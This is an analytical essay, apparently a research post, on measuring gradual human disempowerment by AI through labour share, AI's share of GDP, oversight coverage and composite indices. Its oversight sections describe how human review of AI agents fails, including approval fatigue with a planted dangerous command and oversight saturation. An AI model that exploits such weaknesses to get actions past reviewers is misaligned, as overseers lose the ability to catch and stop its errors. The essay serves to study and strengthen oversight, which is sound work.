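Economists who study automation usually divide production into tasks and ask whether people or machines do each one. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, buyers spend the same amount on each, and people do 60 of them. The labour share is then 60%. If machines take over six of those tasks, the share falls to 54%. If firms then create four new tasks that only people can do, such as checking the machines' work, people do 58 of 104 tasks and the share rises to 55.8%.

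Demand for the remaining human work also matters. Suppose machines do 46 of the original 100 tasks, and those tasks become half as expensive. If customers buy the same amount of machine work as before, spending on it falls from 46 to 23. Spending on human work stays at 54, so the labour share rises to 54/77, or 70%. If customers buy twice as much machine work at the lower price, the share remains 54%. If they buy three times as much, it falls to 44%. In radiology, for example, cheaper scans might lead hospitals to order so many more that they need more doctors to treat what the scans find.

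The labour share might therefore stay high for years while AI takes over more tasks, and then fall quickly once little human work is left to become more valuable. In a simple simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A government that waited for wages or the labour share to fall might get very little warning.

### Other reasons for the decline

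The share also responds to changes that have nothing to do with AI. GDN Online attributes its long decline partly to weaker unions and globalisation. The timing supports this, since most of the fall came before companies had capable AI agents. Scheid (2026) puts the average since the start of 2020 at 55.5%, about 8 percentage points below its 2000 level. Scheid thinks AI is partly responsible for the most recent fall, however. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November 2026 that AI had so far caused "relatively little displacement" of workers, according to Reuters.

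Prices can have a large effect on the labour share. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 3.7% and output per hour by 2.2%, so the labour cost of a unit of output rose by 1.4%. The labour share still fell by 1.8%, so firms' prices must have risen by about 3.3%. If prices had risen by only 1.4%, the share would not have changed, even though pay, productivity, the AI systems workers used and the tasks they did would all have been the same.

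Market power affects the share in a similar way. If c is labour's share of a firm's costs and μ is the ratio of its prices to those costs, then

s = c / μ

Suppose labour makes up 66% of costs. If prices are 10% above costs, the labour share is 60%. If they are 25% above costs, it is 52.8%, the same as the current American figure. A country's labour share could therefore fall from the bottom of its old range to a record low because firms faced less competition, even if machines replaced no workers. This example is only illustrative, but AI could also lower the labour share by reducing competition. Barr warned that a few winning companies might come to dominate the market.

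Trade lowers the labour share when, for example, a shoe company moves its sewing abroad but keeps its brand, and the profits from it, at home. In recessions, profits usually fall faster than payrolls, so the share tends to rise just when workers are losing their jobs and have the least bargaining power.

Economists could try to isolate AI's effect on the labour share by comparing similar firms that adopted AI at different times. This would help them estimate the effect on each firm, but it would help less with the national total, because a firm that adopts AI early may take customers from one that does not. Economists also lack a common unit for comparing the effects of unions, imports and AI, like the one climate scientists have for the causes of warming.

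### Whether the share could fall to zero

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, uses a task-based model to examine what would happen if AI could do every kind of economically valuable work. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale and also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

L is the work people do, Q is the computing power used for the same work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for every kind of work, so that enough computing power could replace anyone, including a therapist or a plumber. He also assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

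He then separates work that growth depends on, which he calls *bottleneck* work, from *supplementary* work. Possible bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Hospitality, crafts and customer support may be supplementary, because the economy could keep growing even if the amount of them stayed the same. An economy cannot grow indefinitely while a bottleneck depends on a fixed number of people, so computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

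Y = A(Q + H)

where H is the computing power needed to do what all workers can do, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. Workers earn the value of the computing power they save, so their share of income is H / (Q + H). If Q equals H, they get half. If Q grows to 99 times H, they get 1%, even though their wages have not changed. With supplementary work the share is lower still, so this fraction is an upper limit.

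Restrepo estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second, and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would therefore perform between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷. Computing power would have to grow between 80,000 and 8 million times, or double 16 to 23 times, before the upper limit on the labour share fell to 50%. At the pace of 1980 to 2007, about ten doublings in 27 years, that would take between 44 and 62 years. The actual labour share could fall much sooner, because it only has to be below the limit and because companies have been building data centres much faster than before.

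In this model, wages do not collapse in the long run. Computing power always has other uses, so it can be worth paying a person to do a task that would otherwise use some of it. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* relates this to the idea that humans might find it useful to trade with ants. Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before advanced AI. According to Fortune (2026), he also thinks that much of today's work may never be automated, because it is not important enough to spend computing power on. A labour share close to zero would therefore be compatible with high employment and rising pay.

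Restrepo's critics doubt several of his assumptions. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that growth in computing power could slow. The price of microprocessors of a given quality fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. They also cite research on visual tasks that computers could already do. It found that employing people for these tasks would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

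Another part of their case is already out of date. In October 2025 they cited the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, as evidence that some abilities might require enormous increases in computing power. That score was 16%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The argument about cost may still hold, but AI reached human performance on this test in about a year.

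Thompson and colleagues also mention scarce materials, such as rare earth minerals, which could limit growth however much work AI does. This scarcity would help mine owners more than workers. A better argument for a lasting labour share is that people sometimes want a human to do the work, as when they watch athletes because the athletes are human. If people always spent a fifth of their income on work they wanted humans to do, the labour share might settle near a fifth instead of zero. Restrepo replies that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor for the sake of that touch. The answer seems fairly clear, but a preference for better medical care is little evidence that people would watch AI athletes instead of human ones.

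The labour share's past stability is weaker evidence about its future than it seems. The forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that workers have received 50–60% of output for at least 200 years, through many waves of automation. In Restrepo's model, however, that stability would last only as long as growth depended on people for some essential tasks. Growth did depend on them throughout those 200 years, so the record cannot show what would happen once it no longer did.

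None of these models gives a date for the fall. Barr's scenarios are conditional too. He described one future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and its benefits spread widely, and another in which a few owners gain most of the income and the labour share keeps falling. If the American share continued to decline by 1.7% a year, it would halve in about 40 years, but this extrapolates from one unusual year. The labour share would suit a forecasting website much better than an "administrative disempowerment" event, because an official agency publishes it every quarter. A forecasting question would only have to specify the series and whether to use the first estimate or a later revision.

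### Income and influence

Even with an accurate forecast of the labour share, we would not know how much influence people would have. Suppose the share falls from 60% to 30% in two countries. In one, pension funds and a public investment fund own most companies, and parliament decides how to spend the public fund's returns. In the other, a few families own the companies. Citizens of the first country would have much more influence, although the labour share is the same in both.

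Ownership and redistribution do not fully replace people's influence as workers. Someone with a pension receives part of a company's profits, but the fund's manager usually casts the shareholder votes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that public payments can also make people more dependent. If most citizens live on money from the state, the state no longer needs their taxes and has economic leverage over them. Thompson and colleagues raise the concern that shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, which would make generous redistribution less likely.

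The labour share can also remain steady while AI takes over decisions. A delivery company might let an AI system hire drivers, choose their routes and dismiss the slow ones, while paying the same total wages. Or a bank might replace 50 analysts, each paid $100,000, with AI and give five executives an extra $1 million each. Its payroll would stay the same, and so would its labour share, although 50 people had lost their jobs and their bargaining power.

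The labour share is best at detecting one danger, that firms no longer need most people's work. It detects this better when pay is spread widely, because a high share then means many people have something employers want.

### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues connect income to political power through *rentier states*, which depend more on outside income, such as oil revenue, than on their citizens. They use a theory from Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani's 1987 work, in which people who pay little tax take less part in politics and the government can use its revenue to keep elites and the army loyal. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, other governments could end up in a similar position.

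The evidence on oil is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. But oil-rich countries may have differed from others before they began producing oil. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for them to become more authoritarian as their resource income grew. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm to democracy appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil revenue that had previously gone to foreign companies.

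Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Its history suggests that governments can receive large oil revenues and still answer to voters if they already have strong institutions. Many rich countries would be in Norway's position if AI profits became a large part of their tax revenue.

AI could nevertheless weaken citizens' position more than oil does. An oil state still needs police officers, soldiers and officials, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over much of their work too. Norway's experience does not show how citizens would fare under a government that could fund itself and enforce its laws with few people.

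If governments stay responsive because they depend on people's taxes, the labour share measures that dependence only indirectly. A government could take all its revenue from company profits while workers received 60% of national income. The fraction of public revenue that comes from taxes on people's wages and spending would be a more direct measure, and finance ministries already have most of the data.

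### AI's own share of GDP

A fall in the labour share does not show where the income went, so Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. If a landlord and an AI company each gain $1 billion, the two gains look the same in an ordinary capital share. Kulveit and colleagues also mention that some AI systems might one day effectively own themselves. The income of such systems would go to neither workers nor human investors.

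National accounts do not show this figure because they classify income by type of payment, such as wages or profits, and an AI system is not normally paid. For example, a law firm might produce $10 million of services a year, of which $6 million goes to its staff and $4 million to its partners. If it replaces half the staff with an AI service that costs $1 million, wages fall to $3 million and profits rise to $6 million. The AI company might spend $200,000 of its fee on employees, and the rest would go to depreciation and profit.

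The two firms' combined labour share would now be 32%. AI's share could be 10% if measured by the fee, or 30% if measured by the wages of the people AI replaced. The accounts would show neither figure, and would not distinguish the partners' extra $2 million from other profit.

Restrepo's model has a clearer definition, the price of computing power multiplied by the amount in use. He finds that computing power's share of income approaches 100% as the labour share approaches zero. To apply this definition today, a statistician would have to separate chips that run AI from chips that stream films. Gondauri and Batiashvili suggest dividing capital into physical equipment, AI models, computing infrastructure and robots. This would make investment in AI easier to see, but it would not show how much of the law firm's profit came from AI.

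AI's share of GDP also depends on its price. Electricity accounts for a small part of GDP, although most of the economy would stop without it. If competition made AI as cheap and common as Barr hopes, its share might remain small too, even while AI did most of the work.

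## Oversight coverage

Income statistics do not show whether anyone supervises the AI systems that do the work. Two hospitals might pay the same for diagnostic software even if a doctor checks every result at one and the results go straight to patients at the other. *Oversight coverage*, the fraction of AI decisions or actions that a person reviews or could stop, would distinguish them. It is also a closer measure than the delegation share of what people fear losing, because someone who can refuse an AI system's decision still has some influence over it.

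### Review before, review after, and the power to stop

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions a supervisor can take. A supervisor *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. Someone *on the loop* monitors the system and intervenes when something looks wrong. Someone *over the loop* sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance.

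The coverage figure depends on what counts as oversight. Suppose a bank's AI system decides 1,000 loan applications a month. A loan officer approves 100 decisions before applicants hear about them, an auditor checks a different 50 afterwards, and a manager can switch the system off at any time. Coverage is 10% if only prior review counts, 15% if later review counts too, and 100% if the ability to stop the system is enough. Like the delegation share, the figure also depends on what counts as one decision.

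Prior review can prevent harm, but it is slow, and *Data Governance* warns that it becomes rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. An auditor may be able to reverse a bad refusal a month later, but that doesn't help if the applicant has already lost the house she wanted to buy. The ability to stop the system is the easiest to claim. The manager has it even if she never looks at the system's output, and she may be unable to use it in practice if the bank no longer employs anyone who can process applications by hand.

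Some useful oversight does not involve reviewing decisions. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers watched their agents and checked finished work, but they also restricted agents in advance and worked out plans with them. A developer who denies an agent access to the customer database prevents many possible errors without changing her coverage figure.

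Coverage is an attractive measure because software can log every approval and regulators can require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems and deal with anomalies, and the American standards agency NIST asks organisations to document their oversight, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes oversight of AI agents as one of three things the public should be able to track.

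Outsiders can sometimes calculate coverage. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 code changes written by AI agents and accepted by public software projects in May and early June 2026. People had reviewed 55.7% of them. The figure ranged across agents from 87.5% for Cursor to 33.3% for Claude Code, though these differences are uncertain because there were so few changes per agent.

### From coverage to control

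Review prevents harm only if the reviewer notices a mistake and can do something about it:

share of bad decisions stopped = c × d × a

Here c is the fraction of bad decisions that reach a reviewer, d is the fraction of those that the reviewer notices, and a is the fraction of those noticed that the reviewer has the authority to stop. If 90% of bad decisions reach reviewers, who notice 20% of them and can stop half of those they notice, then 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 9% of bad decisions are stopped. Reviewing every decision would raise this only to 10%. Noticing 40% of the bad ones would double it to 18%, but organisations usually find it easier to add sign-offs than to make reviewers better at noticing bad decisions.

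This calculation assumes that reviewers see the same proportion of bad decisions as of all decisions. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them bad, and sends a person the 100 it is least sure about. If those 100 include 15 of the 20 bad decisions, c is 75% although coverage is 10%. If the system is confident about most of its mistakes, c could be close to zero.

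Coverage may also be lowest where mistakes are hardest to spot. Anthropic found some human involvement in 73% of the agent actions it studied, but the figure was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

| What to measure | Where the data come from | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Review (c) | Approval logs, code-review records | Whether the bad decisions were among those reviewed |
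| Noticing (d) | Experiments with wrong advice, planted errors | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
| Authority (a) | Written permissions, shutdown drills | Whether people would use their authority under pressure |
| All three together | Override rates | How many bad decisions there were |

Coverage could still work as a single number if d, the share of bad decisions that reviewers notice, and a, the share of those they can stop, were steady, as the ratio of local to global warming roughly is. If d were always one fifth and a always one half, the share of bad decisions stopped would always be a tenth of coverage. Experiments suggest that d varies far too much for this.

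### How much reviewers notice

Anthropic measured d for Claude Code before it made automated checks the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who approved or refused the agent's commands in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Every request reached a tester who could refuse it, so the approvals were almost entirely due to testers not noticing the dangerous command.

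About 17% of testers refused the dangerous command when it came early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Oversight coverage stayed at 100% while the share of dangerous commands that people stopped fell by more than two-thirds.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which supported its change to the product. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, wrote on his blog that confirmation fatigue is real. But he wanted more independent verification of Anthropic's claim that its automated checks resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

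People do not always follow bad advice so readily. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the United States Military Academy at West Point with members of the general public. Participants completed an identification task on their own, then received AI advice and could change their answer. They switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. They may be low partly because participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Boudreaux told RAND that he also writes down his own ideas before he asks an AI model, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him.

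This order also makes over-reliance easier to measure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a method for counting how often wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgment. An ordinary approval log cannot provide this figure because it does not record what the reviewer would have decided alone.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. So if an employer's software lets staff approve a decision with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it, d would probably fall while coverage stayed the same.

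It is often hard to tell how much agreement with an AI is too much. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), AI models flagged possible flaws in AI-generated video advertisements, and five reviewers decided which findings to accept. The reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about how the product looked, although only 46% of those findings matched labels from people who had not seen the AI's findings. This looks like over-reliance, but the study had no independent labels for that round of reviews, so it could not measure how much of the difference was over-reliance. Some reviewers may also miss real flaws when they work alone. Without the AI's findings, one reviewer marked far fewer scenes than a colleague did, but with them, the same reviewer marked almost as many as the others.

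Coverage can stay the same while reviewers pay less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted code changes per quarter, mostly from open-source AI projects. Among changes without detectable AI use, the share that a second person formally reviewed was about 80% in both early 2024 and mid-2026. But reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate for these changes, and to 36% for changes with detectable AI use.

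The typical regular contributor also submitted 183% more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. If these figures are roughly comparable, reviewers were writing at least as many comments as before but spreading them over nearly three times as much code. The code may also have contained fewer mistakes worth a comment, so Bodkin and colleagues say the decline only suggests reduced attention. The decline fits the argument in *Flow-by-Flow* that review becomes nominal once AI output persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails.

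Anthropic's experiment also raises the question of whether an automated check should count as oversight. Its check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, more than six times as many as the testers did. When users switch to it, people review fewer actions, but fewer dangerous commands get through. That is an improvement for someone worried about deleted files, but someone worried about gradual disempowerment could object that one AI system is now supervising another. A coverage figure that included automated checks would not show that AI had replaced some human review, while one that excluded them would make the safer arrangement look worse.

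### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI, which has the advantage that an override requires someone to disagree. Most of the published figures come from AI companies. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. An earlier figure was 93%, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, so the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%.

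There are two very different explanations for such a fall. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions a year, and people override only bad ones:

| | Bad decisions | Share that people stop | Overrides | Bad decisions that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Second year, if the AI has improved | 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Second year, if reviewers look less closely | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |

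The override rate falls from 6% to 3% in both cases, but the number of bad decisions that take effect halves in one and rises by three-quarters in the other. In practice people also reject some good decisions, so the rate could fall just because they stopped doing so.

Anthropic suggests that an approval rate of 97% means many users approve requests by reflex. That may be true, but a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were harmless. The planted command is much better evidence. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, apparently because they paid more attention to plans or found more in them to disagree with. An average over plans and commands would hide this difference.

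Other data sometimes make one explanation more likely. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on users' hardest tasks doubled, so better AI probably explains part of the fall. At OpenAI, agents still needed at least one intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. But Bodkin and colleagues note that intervention rates cannot distinguish people who understand an agent's code from people who just keep asking for changes until it works.

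Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of oversight. New users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, even though experienced users more often let it act without approval. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, but Claude classified 500,000 interruptions and found that only 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

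Review time, which Boudreaux also recommends tracking, is informative mainly when it is very short. A reviewer who approves 2,000 lines of code in 30 seconds has not read them, but one who keeps them open for an hour may have been doing something else. Amplifying found that projects accepted half of the changes by OpenAI's Codex agent within 11 minutes, so nobody could have spent longer than that reviewing those changes before acceptance.

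Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI companies record how their researchers divide their time, including how much they spend reviewing AI output. They also suggest that companies compare the number of defects in AI-generated work that received different levels of review. If closely reviewed code had as many serious bugs as unreviewed code, the review would seem to be achieving little, unless the company had sent its riskiest code to reviewers. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a review, which can mean anything from a glance to a detailed audit.

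### Planting known errors

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests sending reviewers examples they should flag and counting how many they miss. Airports do something similar when their software adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. The organisers know how many errors they planted, so the result does not depend on how many mistakes the AI makes. In the table above, reviewers would catch about 60% of planted errors if the AI had improved, and about 30% if the reviewers were looking less closely.

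A precise result takes many planted errors. If reviewers catch 4 out of 20, the measured rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. With 1,053 trials, Anthropic's margin of error was about 2 percentage points either way.

A commenter on the forum post replied that such tests probably catch many failures of oversight but mostly cover the ones that organisers expect. For example, a bank can plant applications with forged payslips but not a type of fraud that nobody has imagined. To catch that, a reviewer needs to understand the system well enough to recognise that something is wrong.

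Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this understanding with *comprehension audits*, in which independent auditors would choose pieces of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If a fraction f of all the work would fail, n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if f is 25%, and 90 if f is 5%. No leading AI laboratory has tried the audits yet, but they would address a gap in what oversight coverage measures. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. In that category a person supervises and approves the output, so coverage can be complete even if nobody understands the work.

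The commenter also objects that institutions may fail to act on what their reviewers find. A company might ignore a warning because responding would expose it to legal liability, or it might respond too slowly to prevent the harm. A planted-error test that ends when the reviewer flags the problem measures detection (d) but not action (a). The organisers could let the test continue until someone stopped the system, but managers might stop it more readily in a drill than when a shutdown would cost millions of dollars. Companies could learn more by recording how long they took to act on each real warning that proved correct.

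## Combining several measures into one index

The delegation share, the labour share and oversight coverage each miss something that another would detect. For example, when a bank replaces 50 analysts with AI and gives the savings to its executives, its labour share stays the same but its delegation share rises. A composite index could cover all three measures, but its compiler would have to choose a scale, weights and a kind of average, and any of these choices can change which year looks worse.

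The standard guide to such choices is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which this organisation of mostly rich democracies wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It divides the work into ten steps, from defining the concept to drawing the charts. The steps that matter most here are easier to follow with an example. Suppose a country has these scores, where 0 means that people have lost no influence and 100 means that they have lost all of it:

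| Measure | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation (decisions that AI makes) | 60 | 40 |
| Lost labour share | 10 | 25 |
| Oversight gap (AI decisions that nobody reviews or could stop) | 30 | 30 |

Between year A and year B, people took back some decisions from AI, but workers' share of the country's income fell. In which of the two years had people lost more influence?

### Deciding what to measure

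Anyone compiling an index should first define what it measures, because "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured", as the OECD puts it. The definition should then determine which data to collect. An index of disempowerment built only from available data would leave out the ability to take back control, on which the disempowerment thesis depends. Governments publish the labour share, and AI companies log what their agents do, but no country has statistics on whether its institutions could replace an AI system that served people badly.

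The OECD also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. If an innovation index includes both research spending and the number of new products, a country can raise its score by spending more to invent the same things. An AI index that included spending on data centres would have the same flaw. If companies wasted half of that money, the wasted half would still raise the index without reducing anyone's influence.

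Gross domestic product also combines very different things, such as haircuts and steel, but it weights them by the prices buyers and sellers have agreed on. Oversight has no market price, so the compiler of a disempowerment index has to choose its weight by judgment.

### Putting the measures on one scale

*Normalisation* means rescaling measures in different units so that a compiler can combine them. One common method, min-max normalisation, gives 0 to the lowest value in the data and 100 to the highest:

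score = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min)

A lower labour share is worse, so the compiler has to reverse the formula. The American share has fallen from a post-war high of about 65% to a record low of 52.8%. Min-max normalisation would give the record low a score of 100, the worst possible, although workers still receive more than half of the income. If the compiler instead reserved 100 for a labour share of zero, 52.8% would score 100 × (65 − 52.8) / 65, or about 19.

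This choice also changes how much the labour share counts. Suppose it has a weight of 0.3 in the index. A further fall of one percentage point in the labour share would then add about 2.5 points to the index on the min-max scale, if the endpoints stayed fixed, but less than 0.5 on the other scale. Two indices with identical weights could therefore differ by a factor of five in how much they respond to the same fall.

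Past min-max scores can also change. If the labour share fell to 52% next year, that would become the new worst value, and the score for 52.8% would drop from 100 to 94. The OECD notes that compilers have to recalculate the old figures when this happens.

Some indices use ranks instead, which protects them from extreme values. But ranks can't track a worldwide loss. If people in every country lost half of their influence, no country's rank would change. Standardised scores, which show how many standard deviations a country is from the average, have the same weakness if the compiler recalculates the average every year. Compilers can avoid this by keeping a fixed reference period, as climatologists do.

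### Weights as exchange rates

The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted arithmetic mean:

I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The choice of weights can change which year is worse, even when the data stay the same. With weights of 0.5 for delegation, 0.3 for lost labour share and 0.2 for the oversight gap, year A is worse, scoring 39 to year B's 33.5. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, year B is worse, scoring 29 to year A's 24.

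The weights in a sum determine how large a fall in one measure offsets a given rise in another, though people usually think of them as the importance of each measure. Under the first set of weights, a 6-point fall in delegation offsets a 10-point rise in lost labour share; under the second, it takes a 30-point fall. The oversight gap is the same in both years, so its weight doesn't affect the comparison. Year A is worse whenever the weight on delegation is more than three-quarters of the weight on the labour share.

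The OECD describes weights as essentially value judgements, whichever method produces them. Most composite indices use equal weights, which would make year A slightly worse, at 33.3 against 31.7. Equal weighting is also a value judgement, though it can look neutral, because it treats a point of delegation as exactly as bad as a point of lost labour share.

They also depend on how many measures of each kind the compiler includes. If the index counted delegation twice, once by number of decisions and once by money, delegation would have half the total weight. Removing one of two similar measures isn't always right, though. In an index of how ready firms were for electronic business, the share of firms using the internet had a correlation of 0.88 with the share that had a website. A firm can have one without the other, so someone has to decide whether the two measures represent the same thing.

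### Arithmetic and geometric means

In an arithmetic mean, a good score on one measure can fully make up for a bad score on another. The OECD gives the example of a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures, and another that scores 6 on all of them. Both average 6, but if higher scores are better, the first country is doing much worse than the second on three of the four measures.

Compilers who want less of this *compensability* often use a weighted geometric mean:

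G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃

Under a geometric mean with equal weights, the uneven country scores 2.14, while the even one still scores 6. Low scores pull this mean down sharply, so a country can gain more by improving its worst result than its best.

The geometric mean gives extra weight to low scores, which helps only if low scores are bad. In a disempowerment index, a low score means that people have kept their influence, so the geometric mean can hide severe losses. If people had lost all influence on two measures and none on the third, the scores would be 100, 100 and 0, and their geometric mean would be 0, indicating no disempowerment. To avoid this, the compiler would have to subtract each score from 100 before taking the mean, so that the scores measured the influence people have kept.

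| Method | Year A | Year B | Worse year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of losses, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 39.0 | 33.5 | A |
| Arithmetic mean of losses, weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 24.0 | 29.0 | B |
| Geometric mean of losses, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 30.5 | 32.8 | B |
| Geometric mean of influence kept, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 57.1 | 66.2 | A |

The last two rows use the same data, weights and kind of mean. They rank the two years differently only because one measures what people have lost and the other measures what they still have. An arithmetic mean gives the same ranking whichever is measured.

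Other methods allow no trade-offs. One compares two years measure by measure and adds up the weights of the measures on which each year was worse. Year A was worse on delegation, year B was worse on labour share, and the two tied on oversight. With the weight for oversight split equally between them, year A is worse overall under the first set of weights, by 0.6 to 0.4. But this method counts a difference of one point as much as a difference of 50. With three or more years, the comparisons can also form a cycle, as the councillors' votes on the library, the swimming pool and the car park did.

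Adding scores also ignores that one loss can make another worse. Researchers found that several acidic pollutants together damaged plants more than the sum of what each did alone. The OECD uses this case to explain that a sum is appropriate only if the trade-off between any two measures does not depend on the values of the others.

Delegation and oversight probably fail this test. A growing oversight gap matters much more when AI makes 90% of decisions than when it makes 1%. But if both scores are percentages of decisions, we can multiply them. AI made 60% of decisions in year A, and nobody could check or stop 30% of those, so 18% of all decisions were beyond human control. In year B the figure was 12%. This calculation needs no weights, and its result has a clear meaning. We can't include the labour share in the same way, because it is a percentage of income, not of decisions.

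### When a change of units changes the order

An index should not rank two cases differently because its compiler switched from years to months, but this can happen when measures are averaged without normalisation. Suppose an index takes the arithmetic mean of a company's spending on unsupervised AI, in millions of dollars, and the number of years since its staff last did the work by hand. In one year the figures are $2 million and 6 years, and in another they are $5 million and 4 years. The means are 4 and 4.5, so the second case looks worse. If time is measured in months, the means are 37 and 26.5, so the first case looks worse.

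The geometric mean of the second case is 29% higher in either unit, because switching to months multiplies one measure by 12 in both cases and so multiplies both geometric means by the same factor.

The economists Udo Ebert and Heinz Welsch studied this problem in 2004. According to the OECD's summary of their result, only geometric functions can meaningfully combine measures that have a natural zero but unrelated units, such as kilograms and dollars, and every value must be above zero. An arithmetic mean works if all the measures share a unit, even if their zero points differ.

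The problem remains when every measure is put on a scale from 0 to 100, because the compiler still has to choose both ends of each scale. With a geometric mean, a different choice of zero can change which year ranks as worse. Suppose the compiler measured lost labour share from a higher starting point, so that its scores rose by 20, to 30 in year A and 45 in year B. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the geometric means of the losses would become 42.4 and 39.1, and the worse year would change from B to A. The arithmetic means would both rise by 6, so their order would stay the same.

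Someone compiling an index can therefore safely use a geometric mean if the measures have real zeros but arbitrary units, and an arithmetic mean if they have real units but arbitrary zeros. For a score such as "lost influence in politics", both the zero and the unit are arbitrary, so neither mean is safe.

### The price of a year of life

An index's formula can easily hide a trade-off, as happened with the United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI), which combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person into one score for each country. In 2010 the UN replaced its arithmetic mean with a geometric one, so that a good result in one area would no longer fully make up for a bad result in another. Martin Ravallion, an economist then at the World Bank, objected that the change had greatly reduced the value the index assigned to a longer life in poor countries compared with rich ones.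 If a poor country's health system collapsed, its HDI could still rise after only a little economic growth.

We can work out the implied prices from the formula. On the HDI's current scales, the life expectancy score is (L − 20) / 65, where L is in years, and the income score is ln(y / 100) / ln(750), where y is yearly income per person in dollars. The table gives the extra income that would exactly offset a one-year fall in life expectancy if schooling stays the same.

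| Mean | Country with life expectancy of 60 and income of $1,000 | Country with life expectancy of 80 and income of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | $107 | $5,360 |
| Geometric | $61 | $5,550 |

The UN adopted the geometric mean to limit trade-offs, but the change greatly reduced the index's implied dollar value for a year of life in the poorer country. It would be hard to find anyone who would publicly defend the figure of $61, and most people who read the rankings don't know it is there. A defender could still say that some difference between the countries is reasonable, because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person.

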